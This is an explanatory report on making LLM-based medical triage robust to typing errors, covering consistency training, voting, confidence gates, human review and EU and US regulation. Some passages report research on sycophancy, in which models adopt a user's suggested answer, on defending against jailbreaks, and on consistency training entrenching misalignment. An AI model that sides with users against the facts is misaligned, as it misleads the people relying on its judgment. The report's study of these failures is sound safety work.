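Some of this improvement comes from getting the models to answer. The study counts it as a flip when only one version of a case gets a diagnosis, and Claude Opus 4.8 originally left most cases unanswered. On a sample of 200 cases, shortening its action history and changing its response format raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 75.0%, without the reference work or the review. The results for Qwen3.8-27B are better evidence that the harness makes diagnoses more consistent, because that model nearly always answered with or without it. Its flips after insertions still fell by about four-fifths, and its flips after reordering fell by 95%.

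Removing the review lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, and removing the reference work lowered it by 9 to 14.5. These comparisons measured only accuracy, so they don't show which part makes the predictions more consistent. Each proposed diagnosis also needs at least one extra model call.

The review may be less useful in triage, where the whole message arrives at once. On a set of diagnosis questions that gave all the information at the start, the full harness changed accuracy by −0.6 to +4.1 points. The reference pages without the review added 1.6 to 10.7 points.

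### Training on noisy text

Developers can also train a model to cope with noise by adding typing errors to cases with known answers and training the model to give the same answer to both versions. This requires a training run but adds no work for each message afterwards. The added errors must not change the right answer. If a random error turns 8 units of insulin into 80 and the known answer stays the same, the training teaches the model to ignore the dose.

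Zhu and colleagues think remedies of this kind are the most promising, along with models that can fall back on letters when a word is damaged, but they tested neither. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), training models to follow instructions improved their results on clean text but may have made them more vulnerable to typing errors, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make the models more robust.

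### Training for agreement

Most training scores each answer separately, so nothing in it directly rewards a model for giving two versions of a question the same answer. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training LLMs to be self-consistent, proposes objectives that compare several outputs. One simple form adds a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × disagreement between versions,

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

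Bias-augmented consistency training needs no labeled answers. The developer gives the original model a clean prompt x, records its answer y, and trains the model to give the same answer to an altered prompt x'. The loss is −ln p(y | x'), which is small when the model assigns y a high probability given x'.

Suppose the developer draws many answers to the invented patient's clean message, for which "emergency" was the most probable level. The average loss is lowest when the model gives each of the three levels the same probability for the misspelled message as for the clean one, so both versions would get "emergency". But the loss doesn't depend on the right answer. If the model had wrongly rated "routine" most probable for the clean message, perfect training would make it choose "routine" for the misspelled one too.

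A variant, activation consistency training, compares the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its answers. It trains the model to make these activations as close as possible for the clean and altered prompts.

Researchers have mostly used these methods against sycophancy, in which a model adopts the answer that a user suggests, and against jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the effect of a suggestion as

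P(suggested answer | prompt with the suggestion) − P(suggested answer | clean prompt).

The subtraction leaves out cases where the model would have chosen that answer anyway. On another test in that study, five untrained models sided with the user 90% of the time on average. A rate of 50% would mean that the user's view had no influence.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two methods. Training on answers defended better against jailbreaks, while training on internal numbers barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). These results may not carry over to misspelled messages, because a typing error damages the words of the question, while a suggested answer adds a sentence to it.

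Both methods copy whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines this danger in models that already behave in ways their developers did not intend. A clinic should therefore check a model's accuracy on clean messages before training it to treat noisy ones the same way.

Rewarding correct answers as well as agreement reduces this risk. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this approach to systems that look up documents before they answer. The model answers several paraphrases of a question, and each answer earns a reward for matching the correct one and for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. This method again needs known answers, and it takes much more computing. With six paraphrases and four attempts at each, the model writes 24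 answers for every training question.

### Voting

A system can also make predictions on several versions of a message and return the most common answer. Smoothing does this with randomly altered copies and adds a proof. A system that doesn't need the proof can instead use a handful of paraphrases that an LLM writes from the original message. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that LLM paraphrases were comparatively harmless and sometimes raised the scores of open models. Five paraphrases require five predictions per message, plus the calls that write the paraphrases.

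How much a vote helps depends on whether the versions fail separately or together. Suppose the model chooses between two triage levels and is right on 80% of versions. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five answers are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

Now suppose that in some cases every version gets the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and in the other cases the errors are independent. The last two columns of the table show the chance that two messages about the same case get different predictions.

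| Cases where all versions get the same answer | Accuracy of a vote of five | Flips without voting | Flips with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| Half | 87% | 16% | 5% |
| All | 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the model is perfectly consistent and voting achieves nothing, because all five answers contain the same mistake.

Feng and colleagues had five models answer each of a set of diagnosis questions six times. Taking a vote over the six answers changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.9 points. A single answer from Claude Opus 4.8 was right 67.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, a vote of five would have been right about 81% of the time or more, but it was right only 67.4% of the time because the model repeated nearly all its mistakes.

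These votes used the same wording each time. Paraphrases vary the input more, so the model's errors may be less alike, but a typo in the original input can still affect every paraphrase. If the LLM that writes the paraphrases misreads "quindine" as "quinine", every version will name the malaria drug, and the vote will be unanimous.

### When a stable model ignores the facts

Making predictions more consistent can also make a system ignore facts that should change them. This happens when a paraphrase drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", or when training pairs include messages with different doses. Models already ignore such facts even without consistency training.

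*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 5,383 pairs of invented patient stories covering 49 diseases. The two stories in a pair are nearly the same, but in the second an LLM replaced the findings that point to one disease with findings that point to another. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%. After diagnosing the first story correctly, GPT-5 gave the same diagnosis for the second, where it was wrong, 51.9% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

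Better models were not safer by this measure. Of the models tested without extra software, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the original stories (54.3%), but it was right on both stories in only 15.8% of pairs. The researchers chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely, so the rates would probably be lower among ordinary patients.

Tests of medication rules gave a similar result. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed a detail such as a patient's age or kidney function so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6% on questions about a fixed patient and 45.1% on questions with such a change. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty. In a cleaner test using 89 linked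 pairs of questions, the models got both questions right in 20.0% of pairs on average, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

The models were worse at dropping a warning that no longer applied (37.1% correct) than at applying one (57.7%). A general tendency to avoid "None of the above" may explain part of the difference, since it was the right answer to some of the questions where a warning no longer applied. For example, one rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol when kidney function is below 30 milliliters per minute, but the patient's was 52. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the figure and wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but still chose tramadol. In wrong answers to questions where a rule no longer applied, the models mentioned the changed detail 85.6% of the time, and 69.8% of these answers kept the old choice of drug. A doctor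 therefore can't assume that a model used a changed fact just because its explanation mentions it.

Familiar problems make this worse. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) gave six models 50 well-known programming problems after changing a decisive word in each, such as "max" to "min". In 46% of cases, the model's program still passed the tests for the original problem. Hiding the function's name, which hinted at the original task, lowered this to 34%. The remaining programs didn't necessarily solve the changed problem, since a buggy program would also fail the original tests.

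Correcting this fault can create the opposite one. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assembles 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In one case of each pair the facts establish the charge, and in the other a single decisive condition is different, so they don't. Some models convicted in both. Shifting the internal state of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, often corrected the wrongful convictions, but it also lowered the log-odds of guilt by between 0.35 and 0.67 in the matching case, where a conviction was right. With a safeguard for those cases, the drop was still 0.27 to 0.58. The paper measures wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals together, because a model that acquits more people regardless of the facts would do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

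Triage software needs both kinds of test for the same reason. Software that always answers "routine" passes any test with misspellings but fails when the facts change. Software that picks between two levels at random changes its answer half the time when the facts change, which may look passable, but it does the same when only the spelling changes. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about moral questions, where a model that gives everyone the same generic answer would get a perfect score for consistency.

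A clinic can build both tests from one message. "My chset has felt tihgt since this morning" should get the same level as the correctly spelled version. "My chest felt tight for a minute last year, and I have been fine since" should get a lower one. The software passes for this patient only if it assigns the right level to all three versions.

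## Sending uncertain cases to a person

Some predictions will flip no matter how carefully developers clean the text or retrain the model, so a clinic can let its software act only on the cases where the model's confidence is highest and send the rest to a person. A rule called a gate sorts the cases. With a typed decision model, the gate can compare the probability of the top option with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the software acts alone on messages whose top triage level has a probability of at least 0.90, and a nurse reads the others.

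A gate that sends low-scoring predictions to a person makes flips between nearly tied options harmless. The model's top choice was emergency, at 0.52, for the invented patient's clean message and same-day, at 0.47, for the mistyped one, so any threshold above 0.52 sends both to the nurse.

Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides alone. If C is the probability of the top option and τ is the threshold, then

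coverage = P(C ≥ τ), and accuracy when acting alone = P(prediction is right, given C ≥ τ).

The operator can promise that this accuracy will be at least some figure, such as 95%. If the software then decides 800 of 1,000 messages alone, the clinic should expect up to 40 errors that no nurse sees. The promise covers only the average, so it would hold even if all 40 errors were missed emergencies.

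The operator must also know which number the gate uses. Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running open models, calculates its "confidence" field from the option probabilities, and that the formula changed between versions. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, an older version returned 0.632 and a newer one returned 0.844. A gate set at 0.80 on this field would send the case to a nurse before the update and let the software decide it after.

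### Setting the threshold

Operators choose the threshold using a sample of cases with known answers. The simplest method picks the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted sample cases are right, because a lower threshold gives higher coverage. But accuracy on a sample varies by chance, and with 500 accepted cases and a true accuracy of 95%, its standard error is about one percentage point. Because the method picks the lowest threshold that appears to reach 95%, the true accuracy there is close to 95% and about as likely to be below it as above.

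Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires stronger evidence:

1. It starts with the highest threshold that accepts enough sample cases for a test.
2. It counts the n accepted cases and the c right answers among them.
3. It calculates the chance of getting at least c right answers out of n if the true accuracy were only 95%.
4. If this chance is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tries the next lower one.
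5. At the first failure it stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

With 200 accepted cases, the simple method allows ten errors and Learn then Test allows four. With 1,000, the limits are 50 and 38. Learn then Test needs at least 59 accepted cases, by the same calculation that gives the size of a test with no flips.

The order of the tests keeps the risk low even with many thresholds. The method can end at an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes the test, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

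A clinic might prefer a separate guarantee for each triage level, so that good results on one level can't mask errors on another. It would then need enough accepted cases at every level. Brom and Weigang tried separate thresholds for 59 types of request to a voice assistant, with about 17 sample cases for each type. At a target of 99%, a rule based on a lower bound left no cases for the software to decide.

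### How often the promise held

The December 2026 version of Brom and Weigang's audit compares these methods on Jev and several versions of Laya, mostly with voice-assistant requests. For each evaluation, they treated a set of cases, usually 2,000, as the whole population. They drew thousands of samples from it, used each sample to set a threshold, and checked whether accuracy in the whole set fell below the target. They counted the guarantee as broken if accuracy clearly fell below the target for more than 5% of the samples.

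The simple method failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test met it in all of them. The table shows averages over the evaluations for each type of model.

| Model | Samples below target, simple method | Samples below target, Learn then Test | Coverage, simple method | Coverage, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 29.0% | 1.2% | 66% | 48% |
| Laya, as released | 47.7% | 1.0% | 28% | 9% |
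| Laya, with extra training | 32.1% | 1.7% | 74% | 65% |

Learn then Test's record is partly due to caution. If no threshold passes, the software decides no cases, which counts in the audit as keeping the promise. This happened on a set of political claims that the models rated for truth. Jev was right on only 45% of the 20 claims it was most confident about, so no threshold could have isolated a reliable group.

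Brom and Weigang also tested a more permissive method, the Beta rule, which uses the lowest threshold that passes anywhere in the list instead of stopping at the first failure. It had higher average coverage than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations, but it has no guarantee and clearly exceeded the risk limit in one evaluation.

The guarantee of Learn then Test assumes that future cases resemble the sample. Brom and Weigang checked this with about 3,000 new requests in each of two languages, from the same dataset. Learn then Test failed in two of six cases. One failure was marginal, with 6.1% of samples below the target. In the other, 30% of samples fell below the 99% target for Laya with extra training, which had been right on 97.5% of the original requests and was right on 96.5% of the new ones. Near-duplicates of its training data may have raised the earlier score.

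### Typing errors break the promise

If losing one point of accuracy can break a promise, ordinary typing errors can too. Brom and Weigang used the Beta rule to set thresholds for a 95% promise on clean requests, then applied those thresholds to noisy ones. The "mixed noise" in the table combines typing errors in 10% of words with swapped words and missing accents, capitals and punctuation.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed noise | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, mixed noise |
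|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya as released, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya with extra training, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya with extra training, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Brom and Weigang tested typing errors alone and mixed noise, each at three rates in both languages, for 12 conditions. The promise failed in 11 of them for Laya with extra training and in nine for Jev. Learn then Test did no better. They write that the promise held for every system on clean text, but the 18% for the released Laya in Portuguese contradicts this.

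The promise fails under noise because the gate's accuracy starts only slightly above the target and the model remains confident. On clean English text, Jev's gate accepted more than 99% of requests, and 96.2% of those predictions were right, 1.2 points above the target. Mixed noise lowered Jev's overall accuracy by 1.3 points. In a similar test in Portuguese, the share of requests the gate accepted fell from 97.5% to 96.7% under mixed noise, so the gate sent few of the additional errors to a person.

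The same small margin explains what happened in other languages. With Jev's threshold set on US English, a 95% promise held in 8 of 51 other locales (a locale is a language as used in one country). Those 8 were in French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Vietnamese. The promise failed in the other 43, including Spanish and German. Jev's accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points in the locales where the promise held, and by at least 1.2 points in the rest. On average, its probabilities still closely matched its accuracy in every locale, so good calibration was not enough to make the promise hold.

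A higher threshold doesn't reliably protect a single decision either. Brom and Weigang searched for the most harmful typing errors in 200 Portuguese requests, adding one error at a time.

| Errors added | Decisions changed, Laya with extra training | Decisions changed, Laya as released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 59% | 88% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 96% |

For the version with extra training, the median probability of the decisions that changed was 0.9999 before the errors were added. At that probability, the top option leads by more than 9 in log-odds, far more than the shift of 0.5 in the earlier example. One Portuguese request asked whether the city had a groomer just for cats. When "existe" became "exiate", the model took it as a request to play a game, with a probability of 0.92, so a gate at 0.90 would have let the software act on it. These errors came from a deliberate search, and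 random ones do much less damage, but a probability of 0.9999 does not guarantee that a decision will stay the same when one letter is wrong.

### Repairing the gate

Brom and Weigang recommend setting the threshold on cases that resemble real traffic, including its typing errors. They tested a version of this on a simulated stream of 9,000 Portuguese requests in which the share of noisy text rose and fell. When they used Learn then Test to reset the threshold after every 500 requests, accuracy fell below the 95% target in 0.7% of these blocks, compared with 44% under regular retraining.

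The repair required people to check 334 of every 1,000 requests. These included a random 5% of the requests the software had decided alone, because the cases sent to people are harder than average and would give a misleading estimate of the software's accuracy on the rest. Frequent resetting also worked less well when new kinds of request appeared, and 37% of later blocks fell below the target.

Training on noisy text also helps. It raised Laya's accuracy under mixed noise in Portuguese from 93.0% to 94.6% without lowering its accuracy on clean text. But a gate that accepted nearly every request would still miss a 95% target.

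### What an avoided error costs

A stricter gate avoids errors by sending more cases to people. Brom and Weigang measure its price as

extra reviews / wrong actions avoided.

For Laya with extra training and a target of 99%, replacing the simple method with the stricter Beta rule sent about 72 more of every 1,000 requests to a person and prevented about five wrong actions, or about 14 extra reviews for each wrong action avoided. The Beta rule is therefore worth using only if a wrong action is worse than 14 extra reviews, which would take a nurse 28 minutes at two minutes per message. A missed heart attack is far worse than that, but a billing question sent to the wrong department may not be.

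Jev required 78 to 92 reviews. It rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives almost three-quarters of its answers 1.00, so the gate can't separate the doubtful cases among them. In Portuguese, four of the 728 answers it scored 1.00 were wrong.

The first reviews avoid the most errors. The table sorts 1,000 Portuguese requests by Jev's confidence.

| Requests sent to a person | Jev's errors among them | Reviews per error avoided |
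|---|---|---|
| The 100 least confident | 32 | 3 |
| The next 100 | about 17 | 6 |
| The other 800 | about 4 | 200 |

An operator who knows the cost of an error can also calculate the threshold. Suppose a wrong action costs as much as 14 reviews. If the software is right with probability p, letting it act alone costs as much as 14(1 − p) reviews on average, so a review is worthwhile when p is below 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93.

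This calculation works only if the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Brom and Weigang tested it on the released Laya in Portuguese, counting each error as ten reviews. Reviews and errors together averaged the equivalent of 0.99 reviews per request, practically the same as having a person check everything. Correcting the probabilities reduced the average to 0.79.

### Disagreement as a warning

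A model can assign a high probability to a prediction that would change if the message were reworded, so a clinic could test for this directly. The software would run the model on several paraphrases of a message and send the case to a nurse if the predictions differed. Changes in confidence can't replace this test, because Alkaeed and colleagues found them only weakly related to changes in the prediction.

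*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats disagreement between paraphrases as a measure of uncertainty about wording. It measures gaps in knowledge separately, by comparing different models, so agreement between paraphrases doesn't show that a model has the knowledge needed to answer.

How well the warning works depends on whether the model's errors vary with the wording. The invented model from the discussion of voting chooses between two triage levels and is right on 80% of versions. This time, the software acts only if all five versions get the same level.

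| Cases where all versions always get the same answer | Coverage | Accuracy when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 99.9% |
| Half | 66% | 85% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the warning never appears, so no errors are caught. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) calls methods based on repeated answers "structurally blind" to such errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five identical wrong answers get an uncertainty score of zero.

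Combining disagreement with other signals may not solve this. The rule in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) averages three scores between 0 and 1: agreement between three answers, similarity between the answers to the original and a rephrased question, and the share of the answer's words found in supplied documents. The system declines to answer if the average is below 0.45. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time and no documents are supplied, the scores are 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.67, so the system gives the wrong answer.

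Tests that repeat the same wording suggest how common stable errors are. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of triage software, one method gave the right urgency on all ten runs for 43 of 50 scenarios. It was sometimes wrong on six others and always wrong on one, so disagreement between runs would have revealed six of the seven problem scenarios. Stable errors were more common in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). When three models answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points, reaching 87% to 88%, but about one unanimous answer in eight was still wrong.

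The check tripled the computing required, and coverage was only 54% to 62%. At that coverage, a group of clinics that receives 500,000 messages a year would have to review 190,000 to 230,000 of them. Using paraphrases would also add the work of writing them.

On difficult tasks, agreement between a model's answers may not identify any reliable group of answers. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested a model that turned questions into database queries and got 45% of them right. No level of agreement kept the error rate below 40%. With a combination of signals, including judgments by other models, the model could answer 27% of the questions with an error rate of 24%.

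Making a model more consistent can also make disagreement between paraphrases a weaker warning. If training removes the disagreement but leaves the model's mistakes, fewer of those mistakes will be sent to a nurse for review. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for benchmark scores.

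A second model can catch some errors that the first one repeats. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models on general knowledge and school arithmetic. At the same coverage, a signal from the second model gave higher accuracy than the first model's own uncertainty. But models also share mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models from different families all gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, but only 77% and 70% of the time on two sets of harder questions from many subjects.

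### Whether the reviewer gets it right

The figures above assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, reviewing Jev's 100 least confident requests would reduce the errors among them from 32 to 10, and reviewing the next 100 would reduce them from about 17 to 10. Reviewing the other 800 would raise the errors from about 4 to 80.

A strict gate depends even more on good reviewers. Of the 72 extra requests per 1,000 that the Beta rule sent to a person, the software already had about 67 right, so a reviewer has to be right on more than 93% of them to improve on the software.

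Real reviewers' accuracy varies from case to case. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) warns that clinicians may be less consistent on the cases sent to them, because these are more often ambiguous. A nurse who sees the software's suggestion first may also be inclined to accept it. A clinic could measure both effects by adding cases with known answers to the nurses' queue and showing the suggestion for only half of those cases.

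The triage paper proposes sending a message to a person if the models disagree, an answer is unusable, the message is ambiguous, or any model labels it urgent or an emergency. Future systems might act alone when the models agree that a patient can manage at home, provided that staff audit some of these decisions. This would save the most work, but it would also let through the most dangerous stable error, in which every model labels a real emergency as safe to treat at home.

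A gate can take the reviewer's ability into account. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes learning to defer, which trains the model and the gate together. It counts the model's expected loss on the cases the model keeps, and the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking on the cases sent to the expert. The best gate under this method sends a case when the expert is expected to reduce the loss by more than the penalty, so it doesn't always send the most uncertain cases. If a message is so garbled that a nurse would also have to guess, sending it to her adds expense and delay without making the decision more accurate.

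For such a message, the software can ask the patient a question instead. The same paper distinguishes this from handing over the decision, and recommends the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty that matters for the decision. It also has to be a question the patient can answer. Someone who typed "chset" can confirm that the tightness is in the chest, but probably can't say whether the cause is the heart.

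## What a consistency requirement would say in practice

Before a clinic lets triage software act alone on some messages, someone has to decide how often its predictions may flip. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, US guidance on medical devices and US guidance for banks all deal with the reliability of such software, but none sets a maximum flip rate.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and places its heaviest duties, apart from outright bans, on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Under Article 15, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It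 must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise when it interacts with people.

The duty of resilience covers typing errors in a patient's message. The word "consistently" refers to accuracy and robustness over time, so software that stays 90% accurate from year to year performs consistently in this sense even if typing errors flip 8% of its predictions. Because flips can cancel out, a buyer can't infer the flip rate from the accuracy stated in the instructions. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum flip rate. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it includes backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust.

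None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 15 for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. These amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private clinic that buys a triage assistant in 2026 might therefore use it for years without Article 15 applying.

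Lawmakers left the technical detail to standards. If a system meets a harmonized standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards the Commission requested in 2023. By October 2026 only one harmonized standard was out, on quality management. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

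Work on the robustness standard seems to have restarted in August 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of a planned standard, EN 18229, with comments closing in January 2026. By July, a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed transparency as Part 2 and had no part on accuracy or robustness. In the German catalogue, robustness is now Part 5 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and accuracy is Part 4. Both projects began on August 4.

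The finished standard could contain a number or only a method of measurement. A number seems unlikely, since the earlier draft was to contain high-level requirements for AI systems in general. For the method, the committees could draw on ISO/IEC's (2025) draft international standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Outsiders may find the choice hard to follow. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

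Without a standard, a company could show very little and still appear to comply. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The company could answer yes even if half the predictions flipped in a recorded test.

### US guidance for medical devices and banks

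The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize changes to an AI model in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups.

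Neither document sets a numerical threshold for consistency. The manufacturer proposes its own criteria for a successful test, and the FDA reviews them. A limit on flips would fit well into the test protocol of a change control plan, but manufacturers don't have to include one.

US bank guidance used to come closer to a consistency test than it does now. A 2011 document known as SR 11-7 recommended that banks check how small changes in inputs affect a model's output, and treated unexpectedly large effects as a possible sign of instability. Three regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that the new guidance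 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", so it sets no limit on the flip rate.

The new guidance also leaves out AI agents and generative AI, which includes models that write text. Regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" in a passage quoted by American Banker. Banks still have to manage the risks under their general duties, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such models. The guidance does apply to other kinds of AI, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. It could therefore treat very similar software differently. A typed decision model that sorts loan applications writes no text, so it may fall within the guidance, while an LLM that writes out the same decision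 falls outside it.

### Writing the clauses

A clinic that wants a limit on flips has to write its own. It should first define the decision, which for the patient is the triage level that the whole system, including the gate, assigns. It should also define which messages the software may handle. Brom and Weigang note that one version of Laya reads at most 1,024 tokens and cuts off the rest without warning. A patient who mentions chest pain at the end of a very long message might therefore get the same level as one who doesn't mention it.

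The noise should come from real messages. Researchers usually add errors to clean text, but a clinic already has thousands of messages that contain patients' own errors. An LLM can draft a corrected version of each message, and the test compares the predictions for the original and corrected versions. A random sample from the past year will include dictated messages, messages sent at night, and other common kinds. It will miss rare kinds of noise and any that appear later, such as errors from a new phone keyboard that autocorrects words differently.

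A nurse should confirm that each corrected version means the same as the original. The nurse shouldn't work for the vendor or see the predictions, because someone who knows that the prediction changed between versions may look harder for a difference in meaning. Some messages, such as one that names the drug "quindine", have no safe correction. The clinic should count and report these separately, since dropping them would remove some of the riskiest messages from the test.

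A flip rate, the share of patients whose level changes between two versions of the same input, is enough to measure consistency, with one pair per patient. Researchers who study the effect of wording subtract the variation between repeated runs, but a clinic should leave it in, because a patient has as much reason to complain about a level that depends on server load as about one that depends on a typo.

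A triage requirement needs a separate, much lower limit for flips that move an emergency to a lower level of urgency. A single limit for all flips would count a needless visit the same as a missed heart attack. A weighted average isn't much better, because Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of a violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so four minor violations count as much as one grave one.

Testing can't show that a model meets limits as strict as those in some industries. SIL 4, an industrial safety level that Rabanser and colleagues cite, requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. To show that flips are that rare, a clinic would need to test almost 300,000 emergencies without a flip.

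The limit should apply to the 95% upper bound on the flip rate, so that an assistant is unlikely to pass just because the test was small or lucky. If an assistant must meet several limits, the clinic can use the 95% level for each, because an assistant that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that part, and so of passing the whole test.

People who write in a second language need their own sample and limit. If they send one message in ten, a general sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 of theirs. To sample other groups, such as ethnic minorities, the clinic may need sensitive personal data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow organizations that use high-risk systems, and the companies that build them, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

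The test also needs pairs in which a nurse has changed a decisive fact, such as "no chest pain" to "chest pain", and the software has to give the right level for both versions. This may be the hardest part to pass, judging by the medication-safety test of Hou and colleagues.

The clinic also has to plan for failed tests, breakdowns, and messages outside the tested conditions. Usually a nurse would take over, which works only if enough nurses are available. If the software has been deciding on its own what to do with 300,000 of 500,000 messages a year, handing those back to nurses at two minutes each would take about 27 hours of nursing time a day.

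A pass applies only to one combination of model, prompt, option names, gate and serving software, and changing any of these requires a new test. Switching between typed decision models can change which predictions get through the gate, even if the threshold stays the same. For example, for probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, Brom and Weigang's formulas give a "confidence" of 0.85 for Jev and 0.64 for Laya.

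### An illustrative specification

The figures in this example are invented, and a real specification would need the judgment of clinicians and patients. An assistant sorts messages into emergency, same-day and routine for a group of clinics that receives 500,000 messages a year, 5% of them emergencies. "Urgent" means emergency, and the other two levels count as non-urgent, so the invented patient with chest pain would flip from urgent to non-urgent.

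1. The assistant may act alone on messages in English of up to 500 words. A nurse reads all others.
2. The clinics draw test messages at random from the past 12 months. An LLM corrects each one, and an independent nurse confirms that the meaning is the same.
3. A flip counts if the assistant acts alone on the message as sent and its top choice for the corrected version is a different level.
4. The assistant must meet every limit in the table with 95% confidence.
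5. It must decide at least 60% of messages alone, so that it can't pass by sending nearly everything to a nurse.
6. If it fails, nurses read every message until a new version passes on fresh messages.
7. The developer repeats the test after every change to the model, prompt, options or gate, and at least once a year.

| What the test counts | Limit | Cases | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
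| Any flip | 2% | 1,000 messages | 12 |
| Any flip, patients who write in a second language | 2% | 1,000 messages | 12 |
| Flip from urgent to non-urgent | 0.5% | 1,300 messages rated emergency when corrected | 2 |
| Wrong level on either version after a decisive fact changes | 5% | 300 pairs | 8 |

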